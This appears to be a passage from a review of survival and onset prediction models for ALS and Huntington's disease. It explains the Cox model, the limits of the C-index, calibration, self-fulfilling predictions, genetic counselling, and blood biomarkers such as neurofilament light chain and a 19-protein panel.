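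The model ranked patients best in Ulm, but it also substantially overestimated their risk there. It made similar errors in Jena and St Gallen. Patients at these three centres had the longest median survival in the study, 46 to 56 months, and the model had learned its baseline from centres where patients reached the endpoint sooner. Adjusting the baseline for each centre largely corrected the predictions without changing the ranking, so the C-index alone would not have revealed the problem.

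### The Cox model and the order of deaths

In *Predicting prognosis in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Elamin, Bede and colleagues (2015) used the Cox model, the most common model for survival data, to sort patients into three risk groups. As in Dadu and colleagues' forecasts of dementia, the model multiplies a shared baseline rate, here the rate of death, by exp(β·x), where x is a patient's measurements and β is their weights. This factor is the patient's hazard ratio relative to a patient at the baseline rate. The model assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout the illness, so a patient with twice the baseline rate in the first year also has twice the baseline rate in the fifth.

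To fit the model, researchers choose the weights β that make the observed order of deaths most probable. They do this by maximising the partial likelihood:

L(β) = Π [exp(β·xᵢ) / Σ exp(β·xⱼ)]

The product covers each patient i who died, and the sum covers every patient j who was still alive and under observation just before that death. Suppose three patients have hazard ratios of 3, 2 and 1. If they die in that order, L is 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1, which equals 1/3. If they die in the opposite order, L is 1/6 × 2/5 × 3/3, which equals 1/15. Fitting therefore tends to produce weights that give higher risks to patients who die earlier.

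The dates of death do not appear in this formula. L is 1/3 whether the three patients die after 12, 24 and 36 months or after 12, 13 and 14. So the training objective of a Cox model is to rank patients, and researchers have to estimate the baseline separately before they can tell anyone her chances. If S₀(t) is the probability that a patient at baseline survives to time t, then

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(β·x)

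For example, if 80% of baseline patients survive for two years, a patient with a hazard ratio of 2 has a 64% chance of surviving that long, because 0.8² is 0.64.

Westeneng and colleagues wanted absolute risks, so they used a Royston–Parmar model, which fits the baseline and the weights together:

log[(1 − S(t | x)) / S(t | x)] = s(log t) + β·x

The left side is the log odds of having reached the endpoint by time t, and s is a smooth curve. The actual times now affect the fit. In the study's data, this version also performed better than one that assumed constant hazard ratios.

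### Perfect ranking with the wrong dates

The C-index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Let tᵢ be the time at which patient i died or left the study, let δᵢ be 1 if she died and 0 if she was censored, and let rᵢ be her predicted risk. Ignoring ties,

C = (number of pairs with tᵢ < tⱼ, δᵢ = 1 and rᵢ > rⱼ) / (number of pairs with tᵢ < tⱼ and δᵢ = 1)

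A pair of patients is comparable only if researchers know which one died first. If three patients die at 12, 24 and 36 months, all three pairs are comparable. If the third patient instead moves away at 18 months, researchers can still compare her with the patient who died at 12 months, but not with the one who died at 24.

The table gives three models' predictions for the original three patients. A shorter predicted survival counts as a higher risk.

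| Model | Dies at 12 months | Dies at 24 months | Dies at 36 months | C-index | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 1 month |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 1 | 26 months |
| C | 25 | 24 | 23 | 0 | 8.7 months |

Models A and B rank the patients perfectly, but a patient with one year to live who relied on model B would plan for more than three. Model C puts every pair of patients in the wrong order, yet its average error is a third of model B's because all its predictions are close to the average survival time.

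In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to "stop chasing the C-index" and argue that this confusion is widespread. They reviewed 92 papers on survival analysis from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% did not fully match their evaluation to their stated aim. One paper, for instance, set out to predict the time to an event in patients with leukaemia but reported only a C-index. The 72% also includes papers that failed to state or justify their assumptions about censoring, so it is not the share of papers that misused the C-index.

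The standard C-index assumes that patients who leave a study are similar to those who stay, but someone with ALS may stop attending a clinic because she has become too ill to travel. Lillelund and colleagues simulated this kind of problem with a Cox model, using data in which they knew every true event time. As the link between leaving and dying grew stronger, the model still ranked patients almost as well, with its true C-index falling only from 0.634 to 0.609. But its survival probabilities became much less accurate. Their average squared error rose from 0.090 to 0.245, although this varied a lot between simulations.

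Defenders of the C-index reply that models with better rankings usually do better on other measures too, and that a common metric makes studies easier to compare. *predicTTE* (Weinreich, McDonough et al., 2024) shows the limits of the first argument. It compares several models trained on 5,336 ALS patients and tested on 661 others in the United Kingdom. The best model had a C-index of 0.76, similar to that of ENCALS, and a median error of 10.9 months. It predicted survival times significantly more accurately than the alternatives, but its C-index was not significantly higher, so choosing between the models by C-index alone would have missed the improvement.

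Ranking is the right goal when a decision depends only on who is at higher risk. Lillelund and colleagues give the example of prioritising patients for a scarce medical resource. If a clinic has ten places on a programme for the patients likely to decline soonest, model B would work as well as model A. Lillelund and colleagues recommend average error for judging predicted times, and calibration when doctors will act on a probability.

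### Adding patients with advanced disease

Many ALS models learn from PRO-ACT, a public database of patients from completed clinical trials. Trials rarely admit people whose vital capacity has fallen below half of normal, so the database contains few of the sickest patients. *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* compared 3,424 participants in six trials with 5,100 patients from population registers and found that the trial participants had better predicted survival.

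In *Development of a machine learning-based survival prediction model for ALS*, Beaulieu, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by adding 678 patients from the Emory University clinic, all with a vital capacity of 50% or less, to 6,896 from PRO-ACT. The Emory patients had an average function score of 23.5 out of 48 and an average vital capacity of 37% of normal, compared with 37.7 and 88% in PRO-ACT. The model uses gradient boosting with a Cox training objective and predicts only death. Its most important input was how fast vital capacity had fallen since the first symptoms.

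The C-index was 0.821 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.709 in 403 patients with advanced disease from other clinics. The researchers suggest that the difference between the two populations may explain part of the drop. The training data also contained easier comparisons, because a model can rank many pairs correctly just by giving patients with failing lungs a higher risk than patients who breathe normally. The test data had no such pairs, since all 403 patients had poor vital capacity. Similarly easy comparisons raised the multiclass AUC in TADPOLE.

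Even so, the model usefully separated the patients with advanced disease by risk. About 85% of the lowest-risk third were alive eight months after their vital capacity was first recorded at 50% or less, compared with 69% of the middle third and 43% of the highest-risk third. The calibration slope was 0.99, though the model tended to overestimate survival slightly for the middle and highest-risk thirds.

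It is unclear how much the Emory patients helped. They made up only 9% of the training data, and Beaulieu and colleagues do not report how the model would have performed without them. They say a model trained only on advanced patients might do better, but that there are too few such patients to be confident of this.

### What patients live through before death

A patient who learns that she probably has three years left will also want to know how long she will be able to walk, write or speak. Two patients can survive equally long even though one first loses the use of her hands and the other her legs. *Decomposing heterogeneity in disease progression speeds and pathways* (Yada and Naoki, 2026) presents DiSPAH, a method for describing both the order in which functions fail and how quickly they fail.

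DiSPAH is a hidden Markov model. It assumes that each patient passes through six stages of disease that nobody can observe directly, and that each stage makes certain answers on the ALSFRS-R more likely. Patients can move only towards worse stages, but they may skip some, so their routes differ. The probabilities of moving between stages over a time Δt are

P(Δt) = exp(v Q Δt)

where Q is a table of transition rates shared by all patients and v is the individual patient's speed. Someone with a v of 2 goes through the same kinds of changes in half the time, on average.

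Yada and Naoki fitted the model to 264 patients whose illness had begun in the limbs, then grouped the estimated routes into six pathways. In one, patients lost walking and other large movements before hand function, while in another they lost hand function first. They found similar pathways when they applied the model to 2,565 PRO-ACT patients without refitting the stages.

Forecasting was harder. Using data from a PRO-ACT patient's first three visits, DiSPAH predicted the patient's total function score over the next year with an average error of 4.04 points. A version that assumed everyone progressed at the same speed had an average error of 4.17 points, so estimating individual speeds reduced the error by 0.13 points. Using only first-visit data, Yada and Naoki predicted the correct pathway for 55% of patients.

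They then tested whether the predicted speed and pathway improved on a Cox model with predictors similar to those of ENCALS. The figures are C-indices. A loss of function means that the score for that group of abilities fell to 6 out of 12 or lower.

| Outcome | ENCALS-like model | Best model with DiSPAH information |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| Loss of hand function | 0.698 | 0.860 |
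| Loss of walking and other large movements | 0.629 | 0.739 |
| Loss of speech and swallowing | 0.719 | 0.739 |
| Loss of breathing function | 0.763 | 0.762 |

DiSPAH greatly improved predictions of hand function but hardly improved predictions of death. This suggests that a model can rank patients well by survival while missing much of what distinguishes their illnesses.

However, the improvement for hand function may simply come from using each patient's hand score at the first visit. Yada and Naoki predicted speed and pathway partly from this score, while the ENCALS predictors include only the overall rate of decline. A patient who starts at 7 out of 12 is already close to the threshold of 6, so a model that uses the score can predict an early crossing without any information about the patient's pathway. Adding the first-visit scores directly to the ENCALS-like model would test this. The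 results were also unstable. The combination of predictors that worked best for the hands had a C-index of only 0.256 for speech and swallowing, much worse than chance, in the three test groups where the researchers could calculate it.

### Care decisions in the endpoint

Combining death and near-permanent ventilation in one endpoint makes sense medically. Suppose two patients can no longer breathe adequately after 30 months. One has a tracheostomy and lives for another three years, and the other declines it and dies within weeks. Their disease progressed at the same speed, and the ENCALS endpoint gives them almost the same survival time. A model trained only on deaths would have treated the first patient's disease as much slower.

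But the endpoint still depends on the care a patient receives. Ventilation for 16 hours a day can prolong life without counting as an endpoint, so a patient who accepts it may have a longer recorded survival than one with identical disease who refuses it. Some of the 14 centres also defined the endpoint differently. Westeneng and colleagues had no reliable data on riluzole, a drug that lowers the rate of death by about 16%, and did not include ventilation or feeding tubes as predictors. So the model estimates survival under the mix of treatments that European patients received, and cannot estimate how much longer a particular patient would live if she accepted a given treatment.

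Beaulieu and colleagues' model predicts death alone. This outcome is easier to explain to a patient but depends even more on who receives ventilation. They had no data on ventilator use and list adding it as a priority for future versions.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once doctors use a model, its predictions can change the care patients receive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that these changes can harm patients even when the model still ranks patients accurately afterwards.

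In a hypothetical group of 200 people with ALS, half have poor breathing and half have good breathing. Under full care, 40 of the first hundred and 70 of the second survive for two years. A model correctly predicts survival chances of 40% and 70%, and has an AUC of 0.65. Doctors then stop offering feeding tubes to patients whose predicted chance is below 50%, although the tubes would have prolonged some of these patients' lives. Now only 20 of the first hundred survive. Twenty more people have died, but the AUC has risen to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

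If the doctors had instead given the high-risk patients extra care, and 60 of them had survived, the AUC would have fallen to 0.55. The model would therefore look better by AUC after the harmful decision than after the helpful one.

A calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But researchers often respond to poor calibration by refitting the model to recent data. The new model would correctly predict 20%, giving doctors even more reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, it has not changed patients' outcomes and so was useless for those decisions. The pneumonia model that Tal describes carried a related risk, because it had learned from the effects of earlier treatment decisions.

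Westeneng and colleagues suggest that health professionals could use ENCALS to decide how intensive a patient's care should be, a use that could produce this effect. The endpoint could also produce it, because if a short prognosis leads a doctor to arrange a tracheostomy earlier, the operation counts as the predicted event even if it lengthens the patient's life. The ENCALS data end in 2016, before the model was published, so the model's validation cannot show whether either happens.

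### Conversations about prognosis

Despite these risks, a personal estimate is usually better than the general one patients would otherwise get. Doctors commonly tell patients that average survival is three to five years from the first symptoms, but only about 40% of patients fall within that range, according to *Discussing personalized prognosis in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (van Eenennaam, Kruithof and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's online survey of 242 Dutch patients, 66% said they would prefer a more personal estimate, though these patients may have been more interested in their prognosis than those who did not respond.

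The guide for doctors who use the ENCALS survival model recommends asking first how much the patient wants to know, and respecting a wish to know nothing. If the patient wants to go on, the doctor starts with the patient's prognostic group, for example "shorter than average", then gives the group's median survival, and finally the range of months in which the middle half of similar patients die. At each step, the doctor explains that many patients live longer, and some much longer. The guide advises against showing the full survival curve because it may overwhelm people.

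The suggested wording describes the group medians as the time by which half of the patients die. The model predicts death, tracheostomy or near-permanent ventilation, so the wording is too pessimistic for a patient who would choose long-term ventilation. The difference will be small where few people choose it.

There is little direct evidence on how such conversations affect patients. Van Eenennaam and colleagues found 17 relevant studies. Fifteen were solely about advanced cancer, and none included people with a neurodegenerative disease. A later qualitative study, *Discussing Personalized Prognosis Empowers Patients with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis to Regain Control*, reached the conclusion in its title, but it recruited only people who had already discussed their ENCALS prognosis with a doctor.

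Researchers also disagree about who should have access to survival prediction tools. Westeneng and colleagues restricted their online tool to registered doctors, because patients might regret asking or misunderstand the answer. Weinreich and colleagues designed theirs for patients to use as well.

### Trial design

Survival predictions are more straightforward to use in clinical trials. ALS progresses at such different speeds that chance can put too many fast-declining patients in one arm of a small trial, which can hide a drug's effect or create the appearance of one. Researchers can reduce this risk by grouping patients by predicted survival and randomising within each group. This only requires a good ranking, and an error in the baseline does no harm because it affects both arms equally.

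The model can also replace cruder rules for entry to clinical trials. *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* proposes admitting patients by their ENCALS risk score, which combines all eight predictors, instead of excluding everyone whose vital capacity is below a fixed limit. A patient with weak breathing but otherwise slow disease could then take part.

Accurate absolute predictions are essential when a trial has no control group. Beaulieu and colleagues, several of whom work for the companies involved, plan to compare the survival of patients who receive RAPA-501, an experimental cell therapy, with the survival their model predicts for similar untreated patients. The therapy will look less effective than it is if the model overestimates survival, as it tended to for higher-risk patients, and more effective if the trial attracts people who are healthier in ways the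 model does not measure. Both errors can occur even when the model has a high C-index.

### Why the model cannot be used before symptoms

The ENCALS survival model was built for people who already have ALS. It includes the C9orf72 mutation as a predictor, but it cannot predict whether or when a healthy 45-year-old man who inherited the mutation from a parent with ALS will develop the disease.

Of the model's eight predictors, only the mutation is both known and informative for a man with no symptoms. He has no diagnostic delay, because that is counted from the first symptom. His progression rate would be zero points lost divided by an unknown number of months. A doctor could measure his vital capacity, but it would reflect his lungs and general health, not a disease that has yet to weaken his breathing muscles. Nobody knows whether his illness would begin in his limbs or his throat. The model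 also requires his age at first symptoms, which is what he wants to predict.

Filling in the missing values would not help. Every patient in the training data had ALS, so the model cannot represent the possibility that someone never develops it. The model also counts time from the first symptoms, and he has had none. The mutation's hazard ratio of 1.45 means that carriers with ALS reach the endpoint sooner than other patients, but it cannot be used to estimate how soon a healthy carrier will develop symptoms.

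*Current State and Future Directions in the Diagnosis of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vidovic, Müschen et al., 2023) describes a study of 20 people with ALS mutations who developed slight weakness, abnormal reflexes or changes in muscle activity between one month and ten years before diagnosis. To use such signs, researchers need to follow mutation carriers while they are still well and train a model on the time until their first symptoms.

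## Predicting when symptoms begin in carriers of Huntington's and ALS mutations

First symptoms are easiest to predict in Huntington's disease because a genetic test identifies nearly everyone who will develop it. The disease is caused by too many repeats of the DNA sequence CAG in the huntingtin gene. Some people with 36 to 40 repeats never develop symptoms in a normal lifespan, but carriers with more repeats almost certainly will if they live long enough, so for them the main uncertainty is when symptoms will begin.

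### Repeat length and current age in Huntington's disease

The more CAG repeats a carrier has, the earlier symptoms tend to begin. *CAG-Repeat Length and the Age of Onset in Huntington Disease (HD)* (Langbehn, Hayden and Paulsen, 2010) compares the published formulas for this relationship and also tests one that Langbehn's group had developed from the records of 2,913 people, of whom 2,298 had a diagnosis and 615 did not. This formula is a time-to-event model, so it treats the 615 people without a diagnosis as censored at the age when researchers last saw them.

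For each number of repeats, the model assumes that ages at diagnosis follow a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but has slightly more people at the extremes. The mean M and standard deviation S, both in years, depend on the number of repeats c:

M = 21.54 + exp(9.556 − 0.1460c)

S = √[35.55 + exp(17.72 − 0.3269c)]

| CAG repeats | Mean age at diagnosis | Standard deviation |
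|---|---|---|
| 42 | 52.2 | 9.5 |
| 45 | 41.3 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 31.1 | 6.3 |

These are averages over a whole lifetime. Someone who has reached 40 without symptoms cannot have an onset at 35, so her doctor has to remove the ages she has already passed and rescale what remains. If F(a) is the probability, calculated at birth, of a diagnosis by age a, then

P(diagnosis by age b, given none by age a) = [F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

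For 42 repeats, F(40) is 0.088 and F(50) is 0.395. A healthy 40-year-old carrier therefore has a 34% chance of being diagnosed by 50, calculated as (0.395 − 0.088) / (1 − 0.088). Her chance is 12% by 45, 59% by 55 and 91% by 65. These figures assume that she does not die of something else first.

A Huntington's carrier's expected age at diagnosis rises as she gets older without being diagnosed. In *Detection of Huntington's disease decades before diagnosis*, Paulsen, Langbehn and colleagues (2007) calculated that the expected age at diagnosis for a carrier with 42 CAG repeats is 52.2 when she is born and 54.5 if she is still undiagnosed at age 42.

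The model estimates these probabilities precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 93% for the 91% figure. But the carrier's own date of diagnosis remains very uncertain. Half of the people in her position will receive a diagnosis between the ages of 48 and 59, and 95% between 41 and 72. *Huntington's Disease and Huntington's Disease‐like 2 (HDL2) in Martinique* describes three people with 40 repeats whose symptoms began at 42, 58 and 73.

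### Why the model needs carriers who are still well

Most of the older formulas came from ordinary regression on people who already had a diagnosis. For 42 repeats, four of them give an average onset age of 44 or 45, seven to nine years earlier than the survival model. Langbehn and colleagues consider incomplete samples a plausible cause. Living carriers with 42 repeats who already have a diagnosis are disproportionately those who fell ill early, so a formula fitted only to them underestimates the average onset age. A counsellor who used such a formula would tell many healthy carriers to expect symptoms earlier than they are likely to begin.

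Researchers still fit models this way. *Significant underascertainment in Huntington's disease*, a more recent analysis, estimated onset from 6,827 people with 40 to 50 repeats. The sample had no symptom-free carriers, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the result.

Langbehn and colleagues tested their own model on PREDICT-HD, a study of volunteers who knew they had the Huntington's mutation but had not been diagnosed when they joined. Of 610 people followed for at least a year, 81 were diagnosed. The predictions were roughly right but not extreme enough. On the researchers' fitted calibration curve, a predicted two-year risk of 30% corresponded to a true risk of about 40%, and a predicted risk of 5% to a true risk of about 3%. A competing survival model overestimated the risk for the 85% of participants at lower risk.

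The model may be less accurate in other populations. A Dutch national register recorded notably later onset for people with 46 or fewer repeats, and Langbehn and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Later research has tried to explain why onset age varies among people with the same number of repeats. Repeat length explains about 50–60% of the variation in onset age, according to *Age-at-onset in Huntington disease*. *Childhood to Adult Neurodevelopment in Gene-Expanded Huntington's Disease (ChANGE-HD) study protocol* gives a higher figure, 73%, and still uses the Langbehn model to estimate years to onset. Other genes explain some of the rest. *Huntington's disease age at motor onset is modified* links a repeated sequence in the TCERG1 gene to earlier or later onset than CAG length predicts. Another formula, developed from a small sample of parents and children, adds the age at which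 the carrier's parent fell ill.

### What genetic counsellors want from a prediction

The Dutch research consortium CureQ is developing prediction models for Huntington's disease and for types 1 and 3 of spinocerebellar ataxia, an inherited disease that damages balance and coordination. The models use more than CAG length. In *Developing prognostic models that predict onset and progression rates*, Rensink, Bolt and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Dutch professionals who counsel people at risk of these diseases, including clinical geneticists, neurologists and psychologists. When the study appeared in May 2026, no treatment altered the course of any of these diseases, so the professionals judged what a prediction would be worth to someone who could not use it to choose a drug.

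Nearly all of them thought it could help with major life decisions, such as whether to have children, which career to choose, and when to arrange care. For Huntington's disease, some mentioned planning for the end of life, because patients may later lose awareness that they are ill. A prediction of late onset could also relieve someone who tested positive in her twenties and has feared ever since that symptoms would start any day.

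The clinical objective therefore includes life planning as well as treatment. In the threshold rule from the first section, the benefit and harm of acting on a prediction were medical, and a doctor could estimate them. In life planning, they depend on what the carrier values. Two carriers with the same high risk of falling ill while their child is young may decide differently about having one, depending on how much they want a child.

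The harms the professionals described were mostly psychological. One compared a prediction of early onset, on top of a positive genetic test, to a "double hammer blow". Others feared that carriers would lose hope, arrange their whole lives around the predicted date, or start to see every forgotten name as a symptom. Some people severely regret genetic testing for Huntington's, but Rensink and colleagues cite research that found no long-term psychological harm from a positive result in general. They also describe some of the professionals' concerns as somewhat paternalistic.

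Nearly all the professionals wanted accuracy above 90%, and most wanted an age range of four to six years. For the 40-year-old with 42 repeats, the current model assigns only 26% probability to the most likely five-year window, from about age 50 to 55. To raise that to 90%, researchers would have to cut the standard deviation from 9.5 years to about 1.5, which means explaining roughly 97% of the variation that CAG length leaves unexplained.

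But a carrier may not need such a narrow range. A healthy 30-year-old deciding whether to have a child now might want to know her chance of being diagnosed before the child turns 18. The Langbehn model gives about 30% if she has 42 repeats and 82% if she has 45. Either answer could affect her decision, although neither predicts the year her symptoms will begin. The professionals also used "accuracy" to mean different things, including sensitivity, predictive value and the width of a confidence interval, but calibration matters most for a question like hers.

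### Which symptoms count as onset

Several professionals asked which onset the new models would predict. In PREDICT-HD, clinicians diagnose Huntington's disease once they are at least 99% confident that a participant's abnormal movements are signs of it. This label for onset is imprecise because clinicians applied the standard differently and, in 12 of the 81 cases, withdrew the diagnosis at a later visit.

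Defining onset by movement symptoms also omits many of the symptoms that carriers fear most. Rensink and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of carriers had at least one cognitive or psychiatric symptom before their movements changed. A model could correctly predict that a woman's movement disorder would begin at 40, yet be of little use to her if she had already lost her job at 34 because of depression and irritability. Paulsen and colleagues found differences in brain volume, memory and finger tapping that seemed to begin 10 to 20 years before the predicted diagnosis. But doctors cannot count every early symptom as onset, since a carrier may be irritable for other reasons, such as tiredness from raising young children.

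Some professionals suggested using the predicted date to settle such cases. They would be more willing to attribute irritability to the disease if the date was close. Rensink and colleagues warn that doctors who use a prognostic model this way may misdiagnose people. This practice could also corrupt the data for future models. If doctors diagnose carriers sooner because a model predicted early onset, the recorded onset will partly reflect the prediction, much as an ALS survival model can look accurate because doctors acted on it.

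### Neurofilament light chain and the ATLAS trial

A healthy 45-year-old man who inherited a C9orf72 mutation may never develop ALS. *Presymptomatic Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Chen, Li and Jin, 2026) cites a UK Biobank study of 701 people with this mutation, whose risk of ALS or dementia by age 80 was 66%, or 58% after allowing for deaths from other causes. Mutations in another gene, SOD1, vary even more in their effects. Of 122 UK Biobank participants with SOD1 variants considered disease-causing, 93% had no record of ALS. Missed diagnoses and the good health of volunteers may explain part of that figure, and some of these people may still develop ALS.

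Because it is hard to predict from the mutation alone when symptoms will begin, researchers look for signs that the disease has become active. The most established marker is neurofilament light chain (NfL), a structural protein inside nerve fibres. Damaged fibres release it into the surrounding fluid, and sensitive tests can detect it in blood, as Irwin, Sheth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fluid biomarkers for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*.

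In people with A4V, a SOD1 mutation that causes fast-progressing ALS, NfL usually rises 6 to 12 months before symptoms. It rose about two years before symptoms in one carrier of a FUS mutation, and at least 4.7 years before in one carrier of the C9orf72 mutation. If these two people are typical, symptoms could begin months after NfL rises in one family and years after it rises in another.

Other causes of nerve fibre damage also raise NfL. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which NfL distinguished ALS from two inflammatory nerve diseases with an AUC of only 0.58. A rise in a person's level over time is more informative than a single high reading.

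The ATLAS trial uses a rise in blood levels of neurofilament light chain (NfL) to decide when to start tofersen, a drug injected into the spinal fluid to reduce production of the SOD1 protein. *Design of a Randomized, Placebo-Controlled, Phase 3 Trial of Tofersen* (Benatar, Wuu and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan. The participants are healthy adults with SOD1 mutations that cause fast-progressing ALS in most or all carriers. They have a blood test every month. A participant can enter the randomised stage once her NfL reaches 44 picograms per millilitre and has risen by at least 10 since she joined, provided that she still has no symptoms and doctors find no other cause for the rise.

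Half of the people in the randomised stage receive tofersen and half receive a placebo, and anyone who develops ALS can then take tofersen openly. The main outcome is the proportion who develop ALS within 12 months. Benatar and colleagues planned to monitor about 150 carriers to find 28 for the randomised stage. They will accept that early treatment works if there is at least a 90% probability that tofersen lowers this proportion. With 14 people in each group, 12 cases on placebo and 8 on tofersen would meet that threshold.

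In ATLAS, a clinical decision determined the cut-off on a biomarker. Benatar and colleagues modelled how NfL had risen in carriers studied earlier, then chose a threshold that fewer than 5% of people would cross without developing ALS in the following year. On average, they expected symptoms three to four months after someone crossed the threshold. Screening takes about a month, so participants would start the drug only two to three months before symptoms. A lower threshold would allow earlier treatment but expose more people to spinal injections they did not yet need.

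The ATLAS trial has not yet shown whether this works. Chen and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 30 August 2026, cite it for its design, not for any effect of the drug. They conclude that prevention trials still have to establish the clinical value of these predictions.

### A panel of 19 blood proteins

To treat carriers earlier, researchers would need more warning than NfL provides. In *Longitudinal plasma proteomics predict phenoconversion to clinically manifest ALS*, Ran, Wuu and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs of disease in 516 blood samples from 137 people. Thirty-three were phenoconverters, carriers who were healthy when researchers began following them and later developed ALS or frontotemporal dementia. The others were 10 carriers who were still well, 35 patients with ALS and 59 healthy controls.

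1. The researchers compared the ALS patients with the healthy controls on about 5,300 proteins and found 137 that differed. No carriers took part in this step.
2. They then traced these 137 proteins over time, using samples from the phenoconverters and the ALS patients. Ninety-two had already departed from normal levels before symptoms. NfL rose sharply shortly before phenoconversion, while some others, such as CA3 and EDA2R, rose many years earlier. Most of the proteins came from muscle and not from nerves.
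3. A Cox model related each carrier's first sample to the time until phenoconversion, with the 10 healthy carriers censored. A version that gives most proteins a weight of zero kept seven. Carriers with above-average risk scores had a median of 3.1 years before phenoconversion, compared with 12.3 years for the rest. The researchers calculated these scores for the same 43 people they had used to fit the model, so the gap is probably too large.
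4. Logistic regression then estimated whether a carrier would phenoconvert within a fixed time after each sample.
5. A final model estimated the number of years until phenoconversion.

In the fourth step, the researchers began with the best single protein for each period and added others one at a time as long as the cross-validated AUC improved.

| Period after the sample | Proteins in the best model | AUC |
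|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 0.945 |
| 1 year | 11 | 0.963 |
| 2 years | 24 | 0.939 |
| 3 years | 34 | 0.903 |
| 5 years | 25 | 0.897 |

These AUCs are too high because the researchers used the same test results to choose the proteins and to report their performance. They then combined the rankings with their knowledge of ALS to select one panel of 19 proteins for all five periods. Its AUCs were between 0.80 and 0.89, compared with 0.67 to 0.82 for NfL alone. At six months, the panel was no better than NfL. The panel's AUCs are more realistic, but the researchers still chose its proteins using data from the people they tested it on.

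### How far the results apply to healthy carriers

In their fourth step, Ran and colleagues compared carriers who were close to phenoconversion with carriers who were further from it, which is the comparison a doctor needs. They avoided the common mistake of testing the panel on future patients and healthy volunteers without mutations, which would have produced higher but much less relevant AUCs.

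However, some of the "future" cases already had symptoms, because the researchers counted each phenoconverter's first sample after phenoconversion as a case, and 23 people had one. This affects the six-month result most, because few samples come from the last six months before symptoms. As in TADPOLE, these easier comparisons could raise the AUC without showing that the model works in people who are still well. Leaving out the samples taken after phenoconversion would show how large the effect is.

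The first step shares a problem with the Alzheimer's classifiers. The researchers chose candidate proteins by comparing patients with healthy people, so they could have missed a protein that rises early and returns to normal before symptoms. They acknowledge that their approach favours proteins that keep changing in one direction. The comparison was a reasonable way to narrow down 5,300 candidates with only 33 phenoconverters. It used different people from the later steps, so it did not leak information about the carriers into the tests.

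It is also unclear how well the 33 phenoconverters represent other carriers. Twenty-three had SOD1 mutations, including 15 with A4V, although SOD1 mutations account for only about 2% of all ALS. Seven had the 45-year-old man's mutation, C9orf72. Only 10 carriers in the study had stayed well, and the researchers had selected some of them because they seemed likely to fall ill soon.

The phenoconverters (carriers who later developed symptoms) gave 140 samples before symptoms began, but the study is smaller than this number suggests because several samples from one person are not independent evidence. If one person's samples were split between the training and test sets, the model could score better on the test by using protein levels particular to that person. Ran and colleagues do not state in the main text whether they kept each person's samples together.

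Even an accurate test would flag many carriers too early. At the best cut-offs, the panel's sensitivity and specificity were between 76% and 95%. If both were 85% and 5% of carriers were going to develop ALS within two years, only 23% of those flagged would do so. Such a test would greatly help a trial that needs participants at high risk, but a doctor might hesitate to start a drug with serious side effects based on its result.

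### Estimating the date from people who fell ill

The fifth step estimated the time to phenoconversion with a mean absolute error of 1.6 years, compared with 2.4 years for NfL alone. Ran and colleagues fitted this model only to presymptomatic samples from the 33 phenoconverters, because nobody knows when, or whether, the other carriers will fall ill. The older Huntington's formulas predicted onset too early because they, too, were fitted only to people who had developed symptoms.

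Suppose ten carriers have identical protein levels. Six develop ALS after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, and four are still well after ten years. A model fitted to the six would predict 3.5 years for all ten, but only half of them would be ill after five years. In Huntington's disease, the other four would probably develop symptoms eventually, but in ALS some of them may never do so, and the model would still predict a date for each. The 1.6 years is therefore the error for carriers who will develop ALS, and the 45-year-old man does not know whether he is one of them.

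The third step avoided this bias by treating healthy carriers as censored, but it included only ten of them, too few to estimate the chance of never falling ill. A model that addresses the man's question would need data on many more carriers who stay well for decades.

Ran and colleagues suggest that a trial could enrol people whose estimated time to phenoconversion is two years or less and follow them for about 3.6 years. The extra 1.6 years is only the average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, about one in five people who have an estimate of two years and later develop ALS would still be well when the trial ended, as would any participants who never develop it. The researchers do not state in the main text whether they measured the 1.6-year error on people whose data were not used to fit the model. If they did not, the error for new carriers will be larger.

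### A partial replication in UK Biobank

Ran and colleagues had no comparable group of carriers available for a second test, so they used 231 UK Biobank participants who gave a blood sample before developing ALS. The records do not show when these participants' symptoms began. On the advice of British neurologists, they dated onset to two years before the first hospital record of motor neurone disease, the usual British name for ALS and related conditions.

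Seven proteins, including NfL, CA3 and EDA2R, followed patterns similar to those in the main study. UK Biobank had measured 15 of the 19 panel proteins, and estimates of the time to onset based on them had an average error of 2.75 years, compared with 3.61 years for NfL alone. These 15 proteins also did better than NfL when the researchers assumed that symptoms began zero to four years before the hospital record.

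The error of 2.75 years is only slightly smaller than a simple guess might have produced. Times to the assumed onset ranged from almost zero to 11.9 years, with a median of 4.1. If they were spread evenly on each side of the median, guessing 4.1 years for everyone would have given an average error of about 3.0 years. This comparison favors the guess, because the median comes from the test group, which the protein model had never seen. Even so, the replication is better evidence that several proteins add information to NfL than that the panel can predict when a person's symptoms will begin. Ran and colleagues likewise treat it as support for the direction of their findings, not for the exact figures. The replication also did not test the AUCs from the fourth step, and the model estimated onset only for people who had gone on to develop ALS.

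### ALS without a known mutation

Most people who develop ALS have no known mutation, so researchers cannot identify and follow them in advance. Of the 231 people in the UK Biobank test, 203 had no identified mutation, which suggests that at least some of the same proteins rise before this sporadic form of the disease is diagnosed. Irwin and colleagues describe a study of stored samples from three large American cohorts in which NfL was generally raised 12 to 24 months before diagnosis. Chen and colleagues report that about two to three years before diagnosis, average NfL in UK Biobank passed the level that only 5% of comparable healthy people exceed.

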